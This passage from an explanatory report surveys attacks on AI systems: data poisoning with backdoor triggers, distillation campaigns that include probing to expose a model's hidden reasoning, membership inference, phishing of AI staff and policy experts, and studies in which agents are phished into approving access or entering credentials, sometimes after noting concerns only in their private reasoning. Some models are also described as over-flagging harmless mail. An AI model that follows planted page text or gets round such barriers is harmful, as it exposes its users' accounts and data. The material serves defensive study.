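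None of these experiments was a complete attack on a commercial model. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safety rules. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages. When they trained the German-switching model further on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

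The attacker must also get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers harder than writing 250 of them. The difficulty depends on the source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public collection of training text, and far more than 250 documents.

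Developers can respond by recording the provenance of their data, including where each document came from, when they collected it and whether it has changed since. These records won't identify a poisoned page, but once someone finds one, the developer can remove everything else from the same author or site. Filters can remove text that looks abnormal, such as random tokens, but a fluent article with a slanted claim after the trigger is harder to spot. Filtering is also limited because a model can learn a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, as happened in work cited by Souly and colleagues. Developers do have an advantage, because the attacker must commit to the documents before the developer inspects the data and tests the finished model.

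### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries. The attacker needs an account and enough money to pay for the queries. Unlike a thief who copies the weights, the attacker ends up with a different model that behaves somewhat like the original.

The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions and tasks and saves the answers. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful, because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts at tasks, and training then reinforces whatever earned high scores. AI companies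 routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, meaning training their own models on its outputs, without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers who ran networks of fake accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once.

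According to Anthropic, the companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek had it grade answers against set criteria and write out the reasoning behind finished responses. Moonshot targeted its ability to use tools, write code and operate a computer. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

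None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of the case. Anthropic also had a political interest, since it used the same announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

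Anthropic later reported much larger figures. In June it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

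The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI made similar accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had originally accused, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The advisory contains at least one error, in either its dates or its list of models. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

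China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to a translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot has answered one accusation, the agencies' claim that it trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. It had told a Chinese newspaper in July that the model's gains came from changes to its architecture.

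How much a student model can gain is also in dispute. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* and concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. The student's developer still needs powerful chips. Anthropic considers the gains large and says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

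Customers of the companies doing the copying can also be harmed. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on its responses. These conversations included the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, who presumably never agreed to send anything to Anthropic.

Limiting how many requests each account can make does little against an attack spread across thousands of accounts. Anthropic's February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole campaign, which an ordinary busy customer could easily exceed. Providers therefore have to look for signs that accounts are acting together, such as a shared payment method or variations of one prompt. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

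Identity checks at sign-up make fake accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational, start-up and security-research accounts, which resellers exploited most. These checks fail when a reseller uses a key stolen from a real customer, because that customer has already passed them. The METR and Railway thefts show how such keys become available.

Providers can also make the answers less useful for training, for example by hiding the model's reasoning. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers. This requires very accurate detection, because a provider that suspects the wrong account would be giving a paying customer worse answers without telling them. There is some evidence that the defences work. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model,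 according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. New American restrictions on computing power threatened to delay it further.

### Finding out what a model trained on

Privacy attacks seek information about the people and documents in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. This can expose private information that isn't in the record itself. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease.

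Membership inference works because models tend to respond slightly differently to examples they trained on than to new ones, typically assigning them a higher probability. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the attacker needs a point of comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard solution, which Shokri and colleagues introduced. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, some with the record in their training data and some without, then checks which group's output the target's more closely resembles. The attacker must be able to query the target, preferably with access to the probabilities behind its answers, and needs enough computing power to train the shadow models.

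Membership inference is difficult against large language models because they train on enormous datasets and usually see each text only a few times, so a single text leaves a weak trace. Training imitations of a large model for comparison is also very expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, nevertheless tried one of the strongest known versions of the attack on models of up to one billion parameters, and trained their comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

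Hayes and colleagues found that the attack can work, but only weakly in practical settings. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training text than to a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC stayed below 0.7, so the attack ranked more than three in ten pairs wrongly, and an attacker could not safely conclude much about one person from it. But the AUC is an average, so a few unusual records may be much easier to identify, and an attacker who asks about a whole collection of texts can combine many weak signals. Authors who suspect that a company trained on their books could use the same method.

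Recovering training data is a more ambitious attack, because the attacker starts without the record and tries to make the model reproduce it. Models memorise some passages word for word, especially ones that appear many times in the training data. An attacker can type the beginning of a passage and let the model continue, or generate a lot of text and use membership inference to pick out the parts that look memorised. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues used the second method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and recovered passages containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. The attacker has little control over whose details come out and must distinguish real details from ones the model made up.

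Removing duplicate passages before training reduces memorisation, and output filters can block some of what remains. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that limits the influence of any one record. The training program caps how much each record can affect each adjustment of the weights, then adds random noise to the adjustment. In the simplest form of the definition, for any two datasets that differ in a single record, the probability of any particular result from one must be at most e^ε times its probability from the other, where ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses.

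A small ε means that the finished model looks almost the same with or without a given person's record. If an attacker starts out 50 percent sure that the record was in the data, studying the model can make him at most e^ε/(1+e^ε) sure. That limit is about 52 percent for ε = 0.1, 73 percent for ε = 1 and over 99.9 percent for ε = 8, so a company's claim to use differential privacy means little unless it also publishes its ε.

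The noise needed for a small ε makes the model less accurate, particularly about things that appear in few records. The guarantee also weakens when one person's details are spread over many records. The bound for 250 records together is e^(250ε), so differential privacy offers no useful guarantee against 250 poisoned documents. It also doesn't protect documents that an assistant looks up while answering, because they were never part of its training, so access rules have to protect them.

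### Is any of this hacking?

Hacking, defined as defeating or bypassing technical access controls, does not include publishing a misleading web page, even if a developer later trains a model on it. It also does not include asking a chatbot thousands of questions to find out what it memorised. People doing either may be breaking a law or a contract, but they are using a service as its owner made it available.

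Distillation campaigns are harder to classify. Reuters describes distillation itself as legal and common, and a customer who saves the answers he paid for has not bypassed any barrier. The NSA, CISA and FBI complain largely that Chinese companies broke terms of use, but if that were hacking, lying about one's age to open a social media account would be hacking too. Anthropic's critics can also point to a lawsuit in which music publishers allege that it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. Anthropic contests the claims, citing fair use. If training on other people's work without permission is acceptable in that case, lack of permission alone cannot make distillation an attack.

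But the campaigns Anthropic describes involved more than saving answers. The resellers used false identities and stolen credit cards to get round its ban on customers in China, which is spoofing. They also used stolen API keys, which VERIS counts as hacking. One unnamed company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. It had got past a technical barrier that Anthropic built around that reasoning. A definition of hacking that excluded this because the barrier protected the model's output and not a computer would be rather narrow.

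It makes sense to describe how an attacker got access separately from what he did with it. A company that distils Claude through a stolen key has committed both hacking and extraction. Anthropic would need to cancel the key to stop the hacking and detect the pattern of requests to stop the extraction.

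## How does phishing reach AI systems through people?

Phishing gives an attacker the same access as the deceived person's account, so the harm to an AI system depends on whose account it is. Attackers target the staff of AI companies and their suppliers, experts who work on AI policy, and ordinary users of AI products. Many organisations protect these accounts with one-time codes, but two current kinds of phishing get past them. In the first, a fake page relays the victim's login to the real service. Passkeys stop this kind. In the second, the victim approves a login that the attacker started. Passkeys don't stop this kind, so organisations have to restrict the login feature that allows it.

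### What each account opens

An engineer's account at an AI company may give access to source code, internal messages, unpublished test results and the keys the company's programs use. Hacktron's researchers found that even an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account could lead to private code. If the developer has followed RAND's advice, few employees can access the model weights, so a thief who wants them has to identify and deceive one of those few. An account at a supplier may give access to many customers' records or tokens at once.

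Companies often let staff log in once and then use many applications, which also helps attackers. In one intrusion that Microsoft (2026) investigated, an attacker signed in as an employee from an unfamiliar device, then looked through the employee's applications, several management tools and the company's shared files without logging in again.

Academics, think-tank analysts and former officials who work on AI policy usually have no access to anyone's models, but their mailboxes may contain draft advice, private opinions and the names of people in government. Reading that mail is espionage about AI rather than an attack on an AI system. It can still lead to such an attack, because these experts write to people inside AI companies, and a message from an expert's real account is much harder to doubt than an imitation. Microsoft has investigated a phishing campaign against energy companies that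 began with an email from a trusted organisation whose account the attackers had probably already taken over.

An attacker who takes over an ordinary user's account can see the user's past conversations and uploaded files. Jennings (2026), in *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023*, points out that employees type source code, customer data and strategic plans into AI services. Jennings heads research at Push Security, which sells protection against phishing. Many users also connect their assistant to their email, calendar and cloud storage, so an attacker who controls the assistant may be able to reach those too.

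### Fake pages that relay a real login

A simple phishing page copies the look of a login page and saves whatever the victim types. Organisations responded with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides the password, often a six-digit code from the employee's phone that expires within a minute or so. A thief who tries a stolen password the next day cannot log in, because he has no current code.

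An adversary-in-the-middle page gets round this by working while the victim is still logging in. The attacker's server sits between her and the real service and passes messages in both directions. It forwards her password to the real service, shows her the service's request for a code, and forwards the code she types while it is still valid. The real service then sends back a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser presents with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in every time. The attacker's server keeps the cookie, which lets the attacker use her account from his own browser.

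The code fails because it contains no information about where she typed it. The service can check that the person logging in has the right phone, but not whether a stranger's server passed on the digits. Approving the login by tapping a button on the phone fails for the same reason, and the victim has good reason to tap it because she is trying to log in.

A victim who discovers the theft will probably change her password, but the thief may stay logged in. Microsoft told the energy companies to also cancel all active sessions and delete the mailbox rules the attackers had set up to avoid detection. In another investigation, Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-2755 kept its stolen sessions alive by signing in automatically about every 30 minutes until the victims' companies cancelled them. Without these sign-ins, the stolen tokens stopped working after around 30 days.

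A passkey stops the relay because the user has nothing to type. When she creates a passkey, her phone or computer makes a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and gives the other to the service, where it would be useless to a thief. At each login the service sends a random number, and her device signs it with the private key. The signature also covers the address of the page that requested it, and the browser will use the passkey only at the address where she created it. A fake page has a different address, so the passkey doesn't work there, even if she believes the page is real.

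The protection is weaker if the service also accepts a password and code from users whose passkeys aren't working. A fake page can then claim there is a problem with the passkey and ask for the password instead. Attackers also use passkeys as a pretext for their messages, as they did in the campaign that led to the intrusion into the employee's applications and shared files. An employee who knows her company is introducing passkeys may well expect an email with a link for setting one up.

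### Approving a login that someone else started

Typing a password with a television remote is tedious, so many services offer another way to log in, called device code flow. The television shows a short code. Its owner goes to the service's website on her phone, logs in as usual and enters the code. The service then sends the television a token that gives it access to her account.

An attacker can begin the same process on his own computer and send the code to somebody else. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes a kit, first seen in April 2026, that criminals rent mainly through the messaging app Telegram. The victim receives an email that appears to come from a document-sharing service, with a code and instructions to enter it on Microsoft's genuine verification page. When she enters the code, she authorises the attacker's computer,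 and Microsoft issues it the tokens. The attacker can then use her Outlook, Teams and OneDrive without learning her password. Kali365 also supplies AI-written lures and a dashboard for tracking victims, so its customers need little technical skill.

One-time codes don't stop this attack because the victim enters them on the real site. Passkeys don't stop it either, because the victim proves her identity to Microsoft and then grants access to a device she has never seen. Even the standard advice to check the address before logging in does harm, because the correct address reassures her.

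Organisations can stop this attack by turning the feature off. The FBI recommends a policy that blocks device code flow for all users, with exceptions only where the business needs it. It advises administrators to find out first who uses the feature legitimately, since blocking it could cut off equipment that has no other convenient way to log in. It also recommends blocking a similar feature that transfers a login from a computer to a phone. People whose employers have not done this have to rely on a rule of thumb, which is to enter a code only if it appeared on a device they are setting up themselves.

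### Spies who write to AI experts

In May 2024 the email-security company Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group was targeting people connected with an unnamed leading American AI organisation. Fewer than ten people received the emails. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), the sender pretended to be a user having trouble with an AI tool at work and attached a zip file that supposedly explained the problem. The file contained a trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. Cisco had found nearly identical files in November 2023 in attacks on people in Central and East Asia.

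ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* describes what appears to be the same campaign. Proofpoint calls the group UNK_SweetSpecter, and its targets included OpenAI employees, academics and people in government. The attackers chose their pretext well, because an AI company can hardly tell its staff to ignore complaints from users. A passkey would not have protected anyone who opened the file, since malware on an employee's computer can act after she logs in. Companies that receive files from the public can reduce this risk by opening them on an isolated machine.

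A more recent campaign targeted people who study and advise on AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes it to a China-aligned group that the company tracks as TA419. The group had been trying to steal logins from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, and AI policy was an extension of its interests.

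In February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) gives the subject line as "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The US military's use of Claude was controversial at the time, so an analyst might reasonably have expected Anthropic to want outside opinions. From 8 July, the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former leader of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. These emails invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.

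The first email in each exchange contained no malicious link, so security filters had little to catch. TA419 sent a link only to people who replied, and by then they had presumably accepted that the sender was real. The link led through several other addresses to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with a list of documents. Clicking on a document opened what looked like a separate Chrome window with a Microsoft login, but the attackers had drawn the window inside their own web page. They had also drawn the address it displayed, so checking that address would not have revealed the deception.

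The page relayed the login to Microsoft as described above. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, TA419 had added its own program to the kit, which showed the attackers how far each victim had got. It also accepted the "Keep me signed in" option for the victim, so that the stolen session would last longer.

The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts* reports that Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the campaign, at a handful of organisations. Proofpoint declined to name them, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He had received an invitation from "Parker" to join an AI policy project that felt slightly off to him, so he asked others in the field and learned it was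 fake. The real Parker said she knew of two people who had received such messages in early July.

Journalists covering the campaign have not reported whether TA419 got into anyone's account. The attempt on Engler failed, but he is also the target most likely to have come forward. Someone who typed her password into the page might not know she had been phished, and an organisation that did know might keep quiet. The count of targets is also a minimum, since Proofpoint can count only the messages it found.

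Proofpoint attributed the group to China based on its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and China has long denied spying online. The targets also led Proofpoint to suggest that the group was interested in American policymaking as well as in stealing technology. That seems plausible, because a policy analyst's mailbox would be of little use to someone trying to steal model weights.

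Proofpoint advises likely targets to use passkeys and to confirm unexpected invitations through another channel. Engler's check with his colleagues worked and required no technology. Such checks will not work for everyone, because a junior analyst may feel awkward about calling a former White House official to ask whether her email is genuine, and the attackers chose to impersonate people their targets would be flattered to hear from.

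### Lures that borrow AI brands

Ordinary users are more likely to encounter phishing that uses the name of an AI product. In 2026 Push Security found websites advertising fake events, including an OpenAI Academy livestream, an Anthropic presentation at an Amazon conference and a private SpaceX briefing on AI marketing. According to TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites*, the rewards offered included a free ChatGPT Pro subscription and SpaceX shares. Visitors had to log in with a Microsoft or Google account to claim them.

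Visitors who chose Google got a page that relayed the real Google login through a rented kit called VoidProxy. Those who chose Microsoft received a device code generated with Kali365. After they approved it, the site sent them to a relayed Microsoft login, giving the attackers a second chance at the same account. A company that had issued passkeys but left device codes switched on would have been open to the device-code method, and one that had blocked device codes but kept one-time codes would have been open to the relayed login.

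Some attackers send fake invitations through genuine services, where filters that look for suspicious addresses are unlikely to stop them. TechRadar mentions fake Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic events on real Zoom pages, which the malware-analysis company ANY.RUN reported in July 2026. It also mentions later fake Anthropic invitations sent through GoTo Webinar.

Microsoft (2026) describes four other campaigns that used AI-themed bait. It stresses that the attackers used the AI companies' names but did not break into the companies.

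| Bait | Date | What the victim had to do | What the attackers were after | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Awesome AI Windows Plugin", advertised to visitors of free film sites | 13 March 2026 | Download and run a program | Data on the victim's computer, through the Vidar malware | More than 66,000 devices targeted in one run |
| Email about an appeal against suspension of Claude features | 20–22 April 2026 | Open a PDF, follow a link and log in | Probably a Microsoft session, through a relayed login | Emails to people at more than 2,000 organisations |
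| Fake installer for the DeepSeek V4 model | From 24 April 2026 | Download and run a program | Data on the victim's computer, through Vidar | Number of victims unknown |
| Email asking for a new way to pay for ChatGPT Plus | 5 May 2026 | Enter name, address and card number | Card details | 4,500 emails, in a wider campaign that sent up to 100,000 in a day |

The Claude emails probably targeted Microsoft accounts rather than Claude accounts. Microsoft could not confirm this because the last page was offline when its investigators reached it, but the campaign shared addresses and redirection code with others that had ended in a Microsoft login. An employee's work account is usually more valuable to a criminal, since it may give access to the company's AI tools as well as its other systems. The emails accused recipients of breaking the rules and offered an appeal form, so someone who depended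 on Claude for her job had a reason to act before thinking.

The DeepSeek campaign exploited people's impatience to try a new model. DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April, and within hours attackers had set up a fake page for it on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, with DeepSeek's logo and V4's real test results. The first victim that Microsoft knows of downloaded the malicious file about four hours later. DeepSeek had not published an official V4 page on GitHub, and when Microsoft's researchers searched there for a DeepSeek V4 installer four days after the launch, the malicious page was the only result. It also outranked DeepSeek's official page in one Bing search. The attackers had included a text file meant to help AI search tools find the page.

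Vidar is an infostealer, a program that collects stored passwords and similar data from the computer it runs on. If it copies a session cookie, the thief can skip the login, so a passkey will not stop him. The attackers had also signed the "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" with a certificate they obtained from Microsoft by fraud. Windows and its users tend to trust signed programs more, and security software detects them less often in the first hours. Microsoft later revoked the certificate. Employers can prevent much of this by letting staff install only approved software, but that does not protect people at home, who probably owned most of the computers hit by the fake plugin.

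ANY.RUN runs a sandbox, an isolated computer on which customers can open a suspicious file or link and watch what happens. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the company analysed 1,258 submissions involving fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides that steal company credentials and browser session data.

These 1,258 submissions don't measure the number of victims. People submit a file to a sandbox because they already suspect it, and those who were completely fooled never do. Several customers may also submit the same file, and a country with many ANY.RUN customers will seem to suffer more attacks. Comparing AI-themed bait with fake invoices or parcel notices would require counting those in the same way. Microsoft notes that criminals still use such traditional bait widely and successfully.

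Push Security's finding has a similar weakness. Push documented how the fake events worked but does not know how the links reached people, so it cannot estimate how many saw them. Both companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming cases but does not make the cases false. Microsoft's figures are more informative because they cover emails sent and devices targeted, but they don't show how many people lost an account.

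Attackers can also aim such bait more precisely if they know who uses a product. The developers whose details leaked in the Mixpanel breach are obvious targets for a fake OpenAI payment notice, because they all use OpenAI's API and many hold valuable keys.

### A real invitation to a fake company

In June 2026 an attacker tried to phish Push Security itself without using a fake page or a stolen password. The attacker opened an organisation account with OpenAI, named it "Push Security Inc" and used OpenAI's invitation feature to ask specific employees to join. The emails came from OpenAI's real address and passed every technical check on the sender. Jennings accepted one to see what would happen. A single click added him to the organisation, where he found the attacker's account under the name of Push's chief executive, with a payment card already attached.

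The attacker's purpose is uncertain, because Push noticed the invitations at once and none of its other staff had joined. Jennings thinks the attacker hoped employees would mistake the account for their company's own and start working in it. An administrator of the organisation could then have monitored their use of OpenAI's service and possibly read what they sent. The card supports this theory, because without it staff might have been asked for payment and would then have asked their finance department who had set up the account. Jennings also suggests that the attacker could have asked employees to connect the account to the company's other applications, or left harmful instructions in shared projects, though he saw no sign of either.

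This is still phishing, because employees misled about who ran the account would have put company data into it. The usual defences, such as passkeys and email filters, don't help because there is no password to steal and no false address to block. OpenAI's email did warn that the inviter's Gmail address did not match Push's, but that line is easy to overlook in an otherwise ordinary notification. Jennings proposes that platforms make such warnings more prominent, or require customers to prove they control a company's internet domain before using its name. Until they do, employers can tell staff to check with a colleague before joining any new organisation account, and monitor which ones staff have joined.

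## Can an AI agent be phished?

Attackers can phish an AI agent much as they phish a person, at least in researchers' tests. Agents now read their users' email, open web pages and work in browsers where the user is already logged in, so a deceptive message can lead them to misuse their legitimate access. The user may see none of this. Alex Engler noticed that his invitation felt slightly off because he read it himself. If an agent had answered for him, he might have seen only a line saying that it had accepted.

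### Recognising a scam and declining to act

To be safe from phishing, an agent must recognise a deceptive message and refuse the request in it. Tests that use a model as a phishing filter measure only recognition, and an agent that recognises scams well may still comply with them.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites on their own machines and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Each site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. The agents ran on six recent models, and the sites deceived them in 11 to 35 percent of runs, depending on the model. When the researchers asked directly whether each site was a scam, the agents identified 97 percent of the sites as scams, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them.

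The two experiments used different instructions, so an agent that spotted a fraud when asked may have overlooked it while working. But in 220 of the 492 runs that ended in deception, the agent mentioned a specific problem with the site before going ahead. One agent questioned a deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request, as if an instruction to book a rental covered any terms. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a supervisor who read only its responses would have missed it.

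### Emails adapted to the agent

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) measured detection and compliance separately for agents that manage an inbox and choose an action for each email. The detection rate is the share of phishing emails that the agent reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from. The compliance rate is the share for which it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply. The detection rate slightly overstates detection because it includes phishing emails that the agent archived as routine clutter. An agent can fail to detect a phishing email without complying, for instance by sending a harmless reply.

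The researchers adapted their attack to one agent at a time. They started with written instructions that told a language model how to compose phishing emails. In each round, a second model looked at the agent's results and proposed one limited edit to the instructions. The first model then wrote some trial emails, and a judge, also a language model, scored them for realism. If they passed, the agent received a fresh batch, about half of it phishing and half harmless. The researchers kept the edit only if it raised this score:

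J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

D is the detection rate and C is the compliance rate. F₁ combines the share of phishing emails that the agent caught with the share of flagged emails that were phishing. A high J therefore means that the agent missed phishing emails, obeyed them or confused them with ordinary mail.

The emails had to use fictional companies, people and secrets, and the edits could not change those rules. The researchers also excluded text that ordered the agent to ignore its instructions or pretended to come from the system running it. Such text exploits the fact that models struggle to separate instructions from the material they read. Without it, the emails had to rely on persuasion, as phishing emails to people do.

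The researchers adapted phishing emails to each of six agents, all of which had safely handled every phishing email from older public collections. Qwen3.7-Plus detected 92 percent of the emails written from the original instructions and complied with 8 percent. After adaptation, it detected none and complied with 83 percent. GPT-5.4 detected fewer than half of the emails adapted to it but complied with only 9 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash detected all the emails adapted to them.

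Tan and colleagues also combined what they had learned into one set of instructions and tested it on nine other models without adapting it further. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max detected fewer than 10 percent of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45 percent. The other five models detected at least 90 percent, and of those only Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with any.

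Each of the nine models received only 11 phishing emails written from the shared instructions, so one email changes a model's rate by nine percentage points. But the divide is probably not due to luck, because the same four models also did worse than the other five on emails written from each of the six adapted sets of instructions. Some of the safer models were overcautious. GPT-5.6, for example, caught all 11 phishing emails but also reported five of the nine harmless ones.

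The agents may have done well on the older emails because those were easier to recognise. Several of the public collections date from 2005 to 2008. In 180 results from the adapted emails, Tan and colleagues found that agents failed more often when an email presented its request as the next step in work already under way, and less often when it stressed urgency or the sender's authority. Kimi K2.5 complied with one email in which the supposed sender thanked the recipient for some test results, mentioned a Thursday meeting and asked for an access token to finish a connection.

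These correlations were weak, but an experiment supports them. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected two thirds of the emails written from the shared instructions, and GPT-5.4 detected a quarter. When the researchers replaced the suggestion of ongoing work with urgency and authority, both models detected every email. Anti-phishing courses teach people to watch for urgency and authority, and the models seem to have learned to do the same, so an attacker who leaves them out is more likely to evade detection. The older collections are public, so the models may also have trained on them, although nobody has shown that they did.

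### Pages that ask the agent to log in

Websites routinely ask visitors to log in, so a login request does not look like an attack. In *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls a copy of a genuine web page and a fake login page behind it, and adds a pop-up to the copy that presents logging in as necessary to continue. The attacker does not know what the user has asked the agent to do, which model the agent runs on or what safety instructions it has.

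The researchers copied 80 real pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service websites and ran them on their own machines. They paired the pages with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as looking up or comparing information. GPT-4o wrote a pop-up message to suit each page, and language models predicted in two separate evaluations whether an agent would click on it. One evaluation included a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. If either evaluation predicted no click, GPT-4o revised the message. This adapted the attack to the page without using feedback from the agents under test.

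The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the Browser-Use agent software. On average, the agents clicked the fake login link in 93 percent of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86 percent. In nine attempts per page, every page succeeded at least once against every model. The researchers also ran GPT-4o in three agent programs, where the attacks had an average success rate of 79 percent.

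Most agents that clicked the link but disclosed nothing had left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to their task. They may not have recognised the page as fake. Each agent could take only five steps, which may also have stopped some of them early.

Guo and colleagues tried defences in the user's task, in the agent's standing instructions and in the supervision of its actions. All reduced the leaks, but none eliminated them.

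The agents in *LoginTrap* could leak the information because the researchers had included an invented version of it in the background to each task. The agents in *ScamWorld* were much more careful. They went ahead in only 2 percent of cases where a scam site was designed to collect credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, compared with 28 percent where it was designed to collect a payment. They never submitted a password, code or recovery phrase from the user's instructions.

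Newer models may explain part of this difference. Wu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while Guo and colleagues tested earlier versions. The attacks also differed. *LoginTrap* copied respectable websites and revised its messages until they seemed likely to work, while *ScamWorld* copied fraudulent websites and included a warning sign in each. Nobody has run the newer models against the *LoginTrap* pages, so the 86 percent may be out of date, but it would be rash to assume the problem has gone away.

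### Agents that are already logged in

An agent that works in its user's browser can do damage without a password. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, asked agents to summarise a page about whether a billing export was ready. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was holding up the work. Its link to the review led to a consent page, where the agent could approve another company's request for access to the user's account.

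The agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, approved the request in all 53 runs that had no defence in place, although the page described the access as "privileged". In another 20 runs, the user asked the agent to finish any outstanding setup tasks, and a note supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The agent registered the address every time. In 92 runs with a harmless note in place of the false one, no agent took either action.

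As with device codes, a passkey does not help, because the login is genuine. The consent page is supposed to make the user decide, but it can't distinguish the user's click from the agent's.

Hossen then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an explicit rule that only the user's task could authorise access and that text on web pages was untrusted. The attack still succeeded in seven of ten runs. It succeeded in one of ten on an earlier version of the pages, which marked the note as untrusted and used the technical vocabulary of access requests. A company that tests its agent on pages like that earlier version could greatly overestimate how well the agent is protected, because attackers will not mark their own notes as untrusted.

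### How the system prompt changes the result

A company that deploys an email agent writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any email. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how much these instructions matter. He asked 11 models whether to follow the link in each of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails under each of ten system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions. A language model wrote the emails, but the phishing ones contained real malicious links from public lists.

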